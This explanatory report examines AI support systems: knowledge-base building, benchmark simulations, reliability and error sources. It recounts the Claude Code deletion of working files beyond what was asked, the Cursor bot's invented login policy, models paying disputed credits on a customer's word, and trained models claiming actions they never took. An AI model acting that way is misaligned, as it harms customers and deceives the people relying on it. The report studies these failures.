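A model can also write new articles from past conversations, which helps firms that have years of calls but hardly any documentation. *AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built at Dialpad, which sells call-centre software. A small language model extracts general questions from each call transcript, along with the answers that support workers gave. The software groups similar questions by their embeddings, and the model then picks or writes one or more entries to represent each group. A person can review these entries before they enter the knowledge base.

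The team tested the system on a month of calls from 20 companies. GPT-4o rated 91.4% of the roughly 14,000 proposed entries acceptable, leaving about 1,200 that were not. Two Dialpad researchers also reviewed entries from 100 conversations, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's about 90% of the time.

These figures measure whether an entry is general, understandable and faithful to the conversation, not whether the fix works. If a support worker gave bad advice on the phone, an accurate summary of the call turns that advice into an article. The instructions also let the model keep both entries when similar questions have different answers that it cannot merge, so the disagreement enters the knowledge base unless a reviewer catches it.

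Purdue's team found that old tickets are also risky because many end with an action the support worker took, such as adding the user to a queue or increasing a storage limit. A model trained on these replies would tell the next user that it had done the same, even though it had no power to do so. The team therefore had a language model rewrite such replies as advice on how to request the change. Some still got through, including messages that a purchased storage increase "has been applied". Text rules then removed 632 replies that still described an action as done or reported a temporary condition such as an outage, but this also lost some useful answers.

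The team removed names and addresses, then found another 4,557 personal details, mostly usernames, in a second round. It also discarded 1,153 tickets that the model classified as unresolved. It left out the oldest 19,714 tickets, more than half of the archive, because much of that material concerned retired hardware and documentation that no longer existed.

### How much do the old tickets add?

Barezi and colleagues then tested how useful this material was, using 400 tickets kept out of the training data. They trained a small model on the old tickets and also built an ordinary RAG system that searched them. Two language models graded each answer for correctness from 1 to 5, mainly by comparing it with the help desk's own resolution, rewritten as advice.

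| System | Correctness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Small model with no Purdue material | 2.87 |
| RAG over past tickets | 2.86 |
| Small model trained on past tickets | 3.20 |
| Trained model combined with RAG over the user guides | 2.66 |

Training the small model on the tickets improved its results, but having it search them did not. This is an exception to the usual preference for RAG, but the test somewhat favoured the trained model, because it had learned to imitate the kind of reply used as the standard. Its answers were also much shorter than the untrained model's, and the judges rated them less complete.

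The combined system scored lowest, although it had the most information. When its two sources disagreed on a command or a link, it was supposed to trust the user guides, and 78% of its answers followed the guides. Always picking the better of the two sources' answers would have scored 3.41, so the guides and the tickets contain different useful knowledge, but it is hard to know which to trust for a given question. The test also leaves out people who solved their problem by reading a guide, since they never filed a ticket, so it probably understates the value of the guides.

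### Writing articles while solving cases

Most firms once treated writing articles as a separate job, done after the support work or by a different team. According to the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Knowledge-Centered Success* (2027), its members have spent more than thirty years doing it the other way, with support workers writing articles as they solve cases. (The Consortium changed the last word of the method's name from "Service" to "Success" in 2026.)

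A support worker who receives a VPN ticket starts by searching the knowledge base. If she finds the right article, she uses it and links it to the ticket. If a step is out of date, she corrects it or flags it for someone with permission to edit it. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *The Purpose Behind the Practices* sums up this rule for errors as "flag it or fix it". She writes a new article only if none exists, and does so while the case is open, because the customer's wording and the details of the fix are hard to reconstruct later.

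New workers can write only unvalidated articles, which a coach, usually an experienced colleague, then reviews. Fully trained workers can publish to customers without approval, but only designated people may change articles about law or company policy. At some firms, other articles automatically become public five days after workers have used them three times, unless someone stops publication.

Articles need to be published quickly because they are most useful while a problem is new. The Consortium says their usefulness starts to decline 30 days after the problem is discovered, and that many organisations take 60 to 90 days or more to publish. It gives no data for either figure.

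Language models are changing how support workers write knowledge base articles. In a workflow Oracle describes for its support software, a worker closes the case and clicks a button, and a model drafts an article from the case summary and notes for the worker to review. This saves effort because the worker spends less time writing, though more time checking. But a draft can be only as good as the case record, and many tickets, like those at the IRS, do not properly record the cause of the problem. The worker may also approve a fluent draft without thinking about what fixed the problem, which she would have to do if she wrote the article herself.

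The Consortium for Service Innovation's *From Service to Success* asserts that companies using KCS have had faster and better results with AI. This is plausible, but the announcement has no figures, and the Consortium certifies people and software in the method.

### Does automation dry up its own source?

People add fixes to the knowledge base by solving cases and recording what they did. An answering system leaves them fewer cases to solve, so they may also record fewer new fixes. Meanwhile, the products keep changing, and the answers get worse as the articles age. By the time the firm notices, it may have lost the workers who could have written better articles.

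The main objection to this is that the system answers questions the knowledge base already covers, and a person solving the same password problem for the hundredth time would have added almost nothing to it. New problems should still reach the support workers. The Consortium expects that as customers solve more known issues themselves, new issues will make up a larger share of the remaining cases, and the average time and cost per case will rise. It also sees a benefit for the knowledge base, because workers lose interest in writing articles if they keep getting the same questions anyway. The Consortium bases these observations on its members' experience, without measurements.

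The objection is strong for new articles but weaker for old ones, because each routine password case also gave a worker a chance to notice that a menu had moved. The first sign of trouble is therefore likely to be old articles that nobody corrects. New problems can also go unnoticed if the system gives a plausible wrong answer and the customer gives up without asking for a person.

Since ChatGPT appeared, programmers have posted far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where they answer one another. This decline is often cited as a warning, and it shows that people will stop adding to a shared collection when they have an easier way to get help. But it is weak evidence about a support desk, because a question to a firm's own answering system stays in the firm's records, whereas a question that someone asks ChatGPT instead never reaches Stack Overflow. The firm can also pay someone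 to write the answer rather than depend on volunteers, as Stack Overflow does.

Those records are the best answer to this worry. A firm can use them to list the questions where the search found nothing, the customer asked for a person, or the customer came back a few days later, and then decide which articles to write. In Purdue's test, the user-guide search found no relevant passage for 19 of the 400 questions and reported that the guides did not cover them.

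A list of searches that found nothing leaves out most bad answers, because those occur when the search does find something. The list also needs interpretation, because the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.9* separates missing articles from articles that exist but do not turn up in searches, and only the missing ones need to be written.

Laskar and colleagues propose automating part of this work by comparing new calls with the knowledge base. A question unlike any already there would point to a missing article, and a familiar question with a different answer would suggest that the article is out of date. They have not yet tested the idea, which also depends on a steady supply of calls in which a support worker knows the right answer. A firm that automates most of its first-line support would therefore still need people to work out new fixes.

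## Which support requests can these systems handle?

Whether a system can handle a request depends more on what it takes to solve it than on its subject. For example, a single sentence from an article can answer one VPN question, while another requires an account change that the customer cannot make. Requests fall roughly into five kinds.

| What the request demands | Technical example | What the system needs |
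|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Does the VPN program run on Windows 11? | The right passage for the right version |
| Following a procedure | How do I set up the VPN on a new laptop? | Every step, in order |
| Diagnosing with the customer | I can't get to my files from home. | Good questions, and checks that only the customer can make |
| Changing an account | My account is missing from the access group. | Proof of identity, permission and the right tool |
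| Judging an exception | My access ended yesterday, but I need one more day to hand over my work. | Authority to depart from the rule |

One conversation can involve several of these kinds of request. The employee with the VPN problem may first ask whether the service is down, then work through her error message, and finally need her access group repaired.

Answering requests for facts or written procedures depends mainly on search, which the tests described earlier measure. Diagnosis and account changes are harder to test because the system has to act and the customer has to respond. Much of the evidence on them comes from two simulations built at Sierra, a company that sells AI systems for customer service.

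### Repairing a phone that the system cannot see

Both simulations extend τ-bench (tau-bench, for "tool-agent-user"), a 2024 test in which one language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. Another does the support work, with a written policy and tools for changing bookings and orders. Software checks whether the database ended up in the right state. The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk, but in technical support customers also have to change settings and report what they see.

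*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer support at a phone company. The answering system and the simulated customer can each use only their own tools. The system has 13 tools for looking up and changing customers' accounts, and the customer has 30 for actions on a simulated phone, such as reading the status bar or turning off airplane mode.

Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data because her phone is in airplane mode and the company has not enabled roaming on her line. The system can find the roaming setting in her account, but it has to ask her what the phone's status bar shows. She reports that airplane mode is on. The system asks her to turn it off, enables roaming, and asks her to check again. The task counts as solved if her mobile data works at the end, regardless of how the conversation went.

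The Telecom test uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks that software built by combining small faults from 15 groups. The tasks concern lost service, mobile data and picture messages. Each fault comes with a command that causes it, commands that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. The software runs the repairs to confirm that every task can be solved.

The first models tested did poorly. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved 34% and 42% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. GPT-4.1 did better on the tests where the customer only talks, solving 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

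Guiding the customer caused much of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher when they worked from a written ticket and controlled the phone themselves. With a customer involved, success also fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

The best models now solve almost all of these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a results page from an independent testing firm, lists a top score of 99.1%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 98.7%, up from 95.6%.

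This is good evidence that a model can work with a cooperative customer to diagnose a known set of faults. But the model has the troubleshooting procedures in its instructions, so the test doesn't cover searching a knowledge base. The simulated phone also reports its state accurately, while a real customer may turn off the wrong setting and say that it is done. Some simulated customers have limited skills. One, a 64-year-old retired librarian, finds technical terms confusing, and the 2025 models did worse with her than with a more confident office administrator. Barres and colleagues still say the test does not properly model the gap between expert and novice.

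Scores are also much lower for specialist diagnosis, where the causes are harder to trace. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The models had to find each failure's cause from saved records, and the best score in May was 47%. A firm would normally send such problems to its second or third support tier.

### A bank with 698 documents

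The other simulation, τ-Knowledge (Shi et al., March 2026), includes the search that Telecom leaves out. It is set in a bank, but the work resembles account support at a technology firm. The system has to check the customer's identity, find the relevant policy, and make changes with the right tools.

The knowledge base has 698 documents of about 280 tokens each, and the system is tested on 97 tasks. On average, a task needs 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest needs 33 calls. The system starts with 14 tools and can unlock 51 more, but only after finding their names in the documents. A task counts as solved only if the bank's database ends up exactly as it should.

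Shi and colleagues ran every task four times with each combination of model and search method. The table shows each method's best score across all models.

| How the model got its information | Solved in a single attempt | Solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Required documents supplied | 39.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 26.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| File commands | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 10.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
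| Embedding search | 24.7% (GPT-5.2) | 13.4% (GPT-5.2) |
| Keyword search | 24.5% (GPT-5.2) | 10.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Entire knowledge base in the prompt | 11.9% (GPT-5.2) | Not reported |
| No knowledge base | 2.3% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Not reported |

The choice of search method made little difference to the best score. Giving the models exactly the documents they needed helped much more, but even then the best model failed about 60% of the time. Better search would solve only part of the problem, because the models also had trouble working out what the documents required them to do. Putting all 698 documents in the prompt lowered performance, probably because the relevant rules were lost among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

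Systems with similar scores can also differ greatly in how long they keep customers waiting. Using file commands, GPT-5.2 took an average of 26 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.5 took three, although Claude solved nearly as many tasks (24.7%). The median wait for a reply was 187 seconds with GPT-5.2 and 21 seconds with Claude. A customer might accept a three-minute wait for an email, but not in a live chat.

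### One task worked through

In one task, a customer named Jordan Chen has just formed a company and asks to close a savings account called Bronze, open a business checking account, close a checking account called Evergreen, and open a new personal savings account, in that order.

Chen's order cannot work, although it looks sensible. One document rules out a business account for anyone with a closed account, so closing Bronze first blocks the second request. Another requires customers to have held an account for at least 14 days before opening a savings account. Closing Evergreen leaves Chen with only one personal account, which is 12 days old, so the fourth request is blocked too.

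A correct solution goes like this:

1. Check Chen's identity, record the check, and look up the existing accounts.
2. Open the business account. Chen wants no monthly fee and no minimum balance, and only one of the bank's products fits.
3. Open the savings account that suits Chen's balance and number of withdrawals.
4. Move $150 out of Bronze and close it.
5. Move $3,500 out of Evergreen, split between two other accounts, and close it.

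The system also has to find and unlock the tools for opening accounts, moving money and closing accounts. When the system suggests a different order, Chen objects that it makes sense to clear out old accounts first, so the system has to explain the rules. If it gives in or picks the wrong savings account, it fails the whole task, even if the other steps are right.

In technical support, the order of steps can matter. If a support worker removes a lost phone from an employee's account before registering a new one, the employee may be unable to pass the two-step login needed to register the new phone.

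### Where the models went wrong

To find common errors, Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failed conversation and then grouped the explanations. They describe four types.

The largest, at about 23%, combines inefficient searching with unjustified assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many models assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although other accounts had bonuses too. A support system makes the same mistake if it gives Windows instructions without asking which computer the customer has.

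Another 14.5% of failures came from products that affect one another. In one case, a customer wanted the highest possible interest on savings. Some documents advertised a higher rate for customers who also took a certain credit card. Many models recommended that savings account and card together, although a different savings account paid more without the card.

About 5% came from doing things in the wrong order, as in Chen's task. About 4% came from believing the customer too readily. In one conversation, the bank's records showed a disputed payment was still under review. The customer then claimed the bank had approved all the disputes, and many models paid out the credits without checking again.

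These four types add up to 46.5% of the failures, and Shi and colleagues do not break down the rest. The percentages are rough because language models wrote and sorted the explanations. Still, the four types suggest practical safeguards. For instance, the software around the model can require a fresh account lookup before any payment and refuse an action whose conditions are not met.

### Why one test is nearly solved and the other half solved

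Scores on the bank test have roughly doubled since March 2026. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the tasks from τ-Knowledge, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The test has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third is less than one task. The rise since March is large, even if differences between the two test set-ups account for some of it.

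The bank test is still much harder than Telecom, partly because the model has to find the rules. In Telecom, the model is given the procedures, and the faults are new combinations of a small known set. In the bank test, a rule that matters may be in a document about a different product. For example, a search for "close savings account" would not obviously return the conditions for opening a business account.

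Mistakes are also often harder to notice in the bank than on the phone. If turning off airplane mode doesn't restore the connection, the phone still shows no service and the model can try something else. But the Bronze account closes without an error message, and the harm appears only when the next request fails. By then it is too late, because the closed account stays on record.

Long tasks also multiply small error rates. If a task needs *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

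$$P=p^{\,n}$$

A 51.3% success rate over 9.5 steps corresponds to getting each step right about 93% of the time. At 99% per step, the model would complete 91% of the tasks. This is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent. Still, it shows how a system can seem competent at each step and fail half its customers. In Telecom, the average repair takes 2.3 actions for lost service, 4.3 for mobile data and 6.0 for picture messages.

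The Telecom test has also been public since June 2025, so developers have had more time to improve their models on this kind of task. Software can also generate many similar practice tasks. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the test.

Neither simulation tests exceptions to written rules. In one, a bank customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee, and the correct response is to waive the fee for a year. This requires no judgement, because the documentation includes a rule to offer the waiver to anyone who has been a customer for at least two years. Automatic scoring requires one correct outcome, so it works poorly for requests that two sensible support workers might decide differently. For those, a firm has to write a rule or pass the request to a person with the authority to decide.

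### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated customers are easier to help than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. GPT-5.2, the support agent throughout, solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

People wrote shorter messages than simulated customers did and gave less information at once. A person might just ask for help with a return, without the full name, email address and order number that a simulated customer might include in its first message. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those by GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers. People also complained more openly when things went wrong.

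Participants also often disagreed with the automatic score. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The score can be wrong because some of the tasks have wrong answer keys. Customers can be wrong too, because they cannot see the database and may leave happy after the system has changed the wrong order, so customer ratings in real support also call for caution.

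Simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on 18 shop tasks. With people in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five attempts with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five. Chance explains part of the 30.8%, since a system that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth.

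Success also depended on who the customer was. GPT-4o solved 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A single average score would not show this gap, which newer models may have narrowed.

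These participants were playing a role, and neither experiment involved a phone that was actually broken. Someone who has lost their own internet connection may be less patient, but also knows the problem better than a participant working from a page of instructions.

Speech adds further difficulties. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested commercial voice systems on simulated phone calls, and they completed only 29.1% of the calls overall. The researchers connected each vendor's system themselves and tried one configuration of each, so a vendor might have done better with its own settings. They also removed 402 calls, mostly because the simulated caller had departed from its instructions. Even with these limitations, the result suggests that scores from text chats may not hold for phone calls.

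### Faulty tasks and missing failures

A test can also measure success incorrectly. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated τ-bench into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks had either no possible solution or more than one reasonable solution. For example, some instructions did not say which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so a model passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key. Such tasks limit how high good models can score. The Telecom tasks do not have this problem, because software generates them together with their solutions.

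The other flaw raised scores. When a model sent an empty reply or a garbled tool request, the software treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the attempt out of the results if the fault continued. Because no reply is a failure for a customer, Yano and colleagues counted these cases as failures, and the Telecom score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 98.7% to 52.0%.

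The correction hardly changed the strongest models' scores. GLM-5.2, which is level with the leader on the Artificial Analysis list, fell from 98.8% to 98.2%. Claude Fable 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the corrected Japanese version. The near-perfect Telecom scores are therefore accurate for the best models, but a firm should be wary of a small, cheap model that seems to match them. Some large models also score lower, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with 85.1% on the corrected English version.

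Another reason for caution is that Sierra sells answering systems, so it benefits if buyers believe that the task is possible but too difficult to do without help. But the published tests compare other companies' models rather than Sierra's products, and outsiders can run them, which is how Yano and colleagues found the flaws. The choice of tasks is harder to check. In both simulations, the firm has already written down every rule and procedure, which makes its knowledge base far better than most.

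### Does it work every time?

An average score does not show whether a system always fails on the same requests or fails at random. Suppose system A solves 80% of requests every time and never solves the rest, while system B has an 80% chance of solving any request. Both score 80% on a single attempt. A common stricter measure, written pass^*k*, is the share of tasks that a system solves in all of *k* attempts. For four attempts, A still scores 80%, but B scores only

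$$0.8^4\approx 41\%$$

If a system consistently fails on the same kinds of requests, a firm can learn which ones it cannot handle and send them to support workers. When a system answers the same request inconsistently, two customers with the same problem may get different results, and a successful trial run does not mean that the next customer will get the right answer.

In the bank test, GPT-5.2 with embedding search was in between. It solved 24.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 13 of the 97 tasks (13.4%) on all four attempts. If every task had the same 24.7% chance of being solved, it would probably have solved none of them all four times. So it handled a small group of tasks dependably, while its results on a larger group varied from one attempt to the next.

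Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 τ-bench airline tasks, after leaving out 24 with known errors, and a separate test of general office and research tasks. Each model tried each task five times. Their measure of consistency is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

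Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂ₜ* is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Success rates had risen much faster than reliability.

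Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased instructions without changing the meaning, but the models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding. Sensitivity to wording is a drawback for a support desk, because customers describe the same problem in different words.

A system can make up for inconsistency if it can flag its probable failures. Rabanser and colleagues had each model rate its confidence after finishing a task. On the airline tasks, recent models were generally better than older ones at reporting higher confidence when they had succeeded than when they had failed. After testing such scores on its own support requests, a firm could use them to decide which conversations to hand over to staff.

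The reliability a system needs depends on its use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable answering system.

### From test scores to real requests

A test score is not the share of real requests that a system would resolve, because researchers choose the tasks and customers choose the requests. If *wᵢ* is the share of a firm's requests that are of kind *i*, and *rᵢ* is the share of those that the system solves, its resolution rate is

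$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose a system resolves 90% of requests for facts or procedures and 50% of all other requests. It would resolve 78% overall if requests for facts or procedures made up 70% of the total, but 62% if they made up 30%. A higher resolution rate at one firm may therefore only mean that its customers ask easier questions.

The resolution rate also depends on what counts as resolved. Suppose 1,000 customers use an answering system: 300 confirm that it solved their problem, 250 ask for a person, and 450 leave without doing either. Within a week, 100 of the 450 come back about the same problem. The firm could report a resolution rate of 30% if it counts only confirmed solutions, or 65% if it counts everyone who neither asked for a person nor came back. It could also report 75% by counting everyone who did not ask for a person, but that is a deflection rate, not a resolution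 rate.

Counts from real support desks differ in this way. In the figures given earlier, IBM's researchers counted questions that got a prepared answer, while the IRS's auditors counted tickets that stayed with the first group. Neither count shows how many problems were solved. At Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, only 5.8% of chats counted as suitable for automation in 2024, as a later section explains.

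None of these is a resolution rate for a current answering system. A firm can estimate its own rate by taking a random sample of recent requests, sorting them by what they require, and running each one several times on a copy of its systems. Experts can then check whether each answer or account change was right. After launch, the firm can compare the results with confirmed solutions and repeat contacts for each kind of request. These tests don't measure the value of each resolution, which depends on what a support worker would have cost.

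## How do wrong answers arise, and what happens when they reach a customer?

A wrong answer can arise at any step between the knowledge base and the final action. The customer usually can't tell that the answer is wrong, because a fix for the wrong version of a product looks as clear and polite as the right one.

| Error | Step where it begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No article exists | Knowledge base | A new VPN release fails with one model of home router. Nobody has written this up, so the search returns general advice on logins. |
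| Two articles conflict | Knowledge base | One page links to the current VPN installer, and a forgotten copy of the page links to an old one. |
| The article exists but is not found | Splitting, search or re-ranking | The employee writes that her shared folders have vanished. The fix is in an article whose title is a certificate error. |
| The article is for another version | Search | The steps come from the Windows 10 guide and name a menu that Windows 11 does not have. |
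| The model misreads the article | Writing | The fix works only on company laptops. The answer leaves this out, and the employee tries it on her own computer. |
| The model fills a gap | Writing | No passage explains why users keep getting logged out, so the model states that the licence covers only one device. |
| The answer is right but the action is wrong | Action | The system correctly offers to reset the employee's two-step login, then resets the account of a colleague with the same name. |

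### Which step fails most often

To repair a system, a firm has to find the first step that failed, because its mistakes carry over into later steps. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing failed answers, therefore assigns each error to the earliest component that made the right answer impossible to produce.

For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a typical RAG system and asked it 3,108 questions about financial, legal and medical documents. A language model with access to the correct answers marked 832 of the system's answers (27%) as wrong. The researchers checked 406 of these by hand, confirmed 377 as errors and labelled each with the first step that had failed. Software then labelled all 832.

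| First step that failed | Researchers' labels (377 errors) | Software's labels (832 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the documents | 20% | 29% |
| Search | 43% | 31% |
| Re-ranking | 12% | 7% |
| Writing | 25% | 33% |

The software agreed with the researchers on where an error began only 58% of the time, so the researchers' labels are the better guide. By either count, at least two-thirds of the errors began before the model wrote anything. In one example, the search for a question about the Philippines missed a passage explaining that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, because the passage did not name the country.

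Among errors that began in the writing step, the software counted 178 cases of misreading and 34 of fabrication. In one misreading, the model was asked what sentences two defendants had received. It gave one sentence correctly but reported that the other defendant had a right to appeal. The fabrication count excludes answers that the model invented after a failed search, which were counted as search errors.

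*TaSR-RAG* (2026) also found many errors in the writing step. In a sample of that system's errors where the search had found the evidence, 64.5% arose after re-ranking. Some of these came from abbreviations, date formats and answers that the text only implied, all of which are common in support articles.

Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. These search improvements reduced errors from 832 to 534, but errors in the writing step rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and cases of fabrication rose from 34 to 53.

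The study deliberately leaves out faults in the documents themselves. A real support desk has outdated and conflicting articles, so the knowledge base may cause a large share of its errors. The study also doesn't cover actions. The bank simulation described earlier includes several mistaken actions, such as closing accounts in the wrong order.

### Do models admit that the answer is missing?

When no article contains the fix, the system should reply that it has no answer and hand the case to support staff. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often 27 language models do this, using the public wiki of the video game Minecraft because its dated pages show when each fact first appeared.

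The models could search 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in those pages. The other 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later, so the search could not find their answers. The researchers also checked whether the models might have learned those 300 answers in training. They ran 13 of the models both with and without a reasoning stage before answering, for a total of 40 set-ups.

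One question was how many armour points copper armour gives a horse. The documents did not yet cover copper armour, and the search returned passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points. The right answer is 4. Only Gemma's reply counted as correct, because nothing in the passages supported Qwen's claim that the item did not exist.

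| What the model could use | Correctly declined when the answer was missing | Accuracy when the answer was in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search made the models much more likely to admit that they did not know, but on average they still gave an unfounded denial or an unsupported answer to about 44% of the questions they should have declined.

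Searching again made models less likely to decline when they should and barely improved accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct declining, and so did adding both query rewriting and re-ranking, for all 12 models tested. These standard ways to find more relevant material also bring in more material that is almost relevant.

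*CLADE* (2026) measured the effect of such near misses on 856 biomedical questions. Some passages mentioned only the answer's broader family, and others mentioned neither the answer nor its family. Three small models declined to answer 13.8 percentage points less often when the passage mentioned the family. In technical support, an article about a range of routers may similarly lead a model to answer a question about a specific router that the article does not cover.

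Unfounded denials are a particular problem in support because products change faster than the articles about them. A customer who asks about yesterday's update may hear that it does not exist. Elastic's assistant made this mistake with two released versions of the company's own software.

Each Minecraft question began with a short account of what the player was doing, and removing it also made all ten models tested more likely to decline correctly. Customers often write this kind of background, and it can lead a search to familiar articles that lack the fact they need.

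These results look much worse than those of Sun and colleagues, whose GPT-5.4 system recognised all 20 of its unanswerable questions. Sun and colleagues tested one strong model on a few questions, while 20 of the 27 models in the Minecraft test were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Thakur and colleagues also let the models answer from their own knowledge, which makes declining harder. But newer and larger models were no better at declining than older and smaller ones, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem. The firm can test a model by asking it questions that the firm's articles don't answer.

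### Why a wrong instruction can be worse than none

A customer who follows a wrong instruction can end up with a second fault, whereas one who is told that the system has no answer reaches a support worker with the original fault unchanged.

Suppose the employee's VPN fails because of her access group, but the system tells her to change her password. She does, and her phone keeps trying to fetch her email with the old one. After several failed attempts, the account locks. Now she can't get to her email or her files. The support worker has to unlock the account and work out what she changed before looking for the original fault. The new symptoms may also lead the worker to misdiagnose it.

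Some steps can't be undone. Resetting a laptop to factory settings may fix a software fault but delete the only copy of someone's work. Software that acts by itself can also do damage very quickly. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") relays a developer's account of an accident with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The developer had asked it to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the working files. Ten earlier tasks in the same job had gone well. But the test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the working files, and the clean-up followed those links. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 working files.

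The request was reasonable and the plan was correct, but the action went wrong. Although this was not a support system, a support tool that clears a full disk or removes a damaged user profile could make the same mistake.

An answering system can also repeat one mistake to every customer who asks the same question, whereas a support worker who misremembers a procedure misleads a few callers, and a colleague may notice the error.

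### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a program that helps people write software, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One emailed the company's support address. The reply, quoted in eWeek, came from "Sam" and said the logouts were intentional because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Sam was an answering system, and the rule did not exist. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where others took it as confirmation of a new policy. Many programmers use several computers, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, a Cursor representative replied on Reddit three hours later that there was no such policy and that an AI support bot had answered incorrectly.

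Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then apologised. The Register, as summarised in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, reported that a fault in how the program handled login sessions probably caused the logouts. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that customers also complained that the company had not told them Sam was not a person. Nobody outside the company knows how many customers left, or what documents, if any, the system had searched.

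The customers had found a real bug. A reply that support was investigating would have been accurate and probably would have done Cursor no harm. The invented rule instead presented a temporary fault as a permanent restriction, which gave customers a reason to cancel. It also gave them a reason to stop reporting the bug, because they would think the behavior was intended.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

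Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares. According to that page, the discount did not apply once the trip was over.

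Moffatt bought tickets in both directions, applied for the discount within a week and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The representative said that the airline would update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the firm owed the customer a duty of care, the information was wrong, the firm was careless in giving it, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost money as a result.

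Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

The airline's other main argument was that Moffatt could have found the right information through the link. Rivers rejected this too, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it did not supply a copy of them. A firm that produced clear terms might succeed with the same defence.

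Moffatt had asked for $880. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

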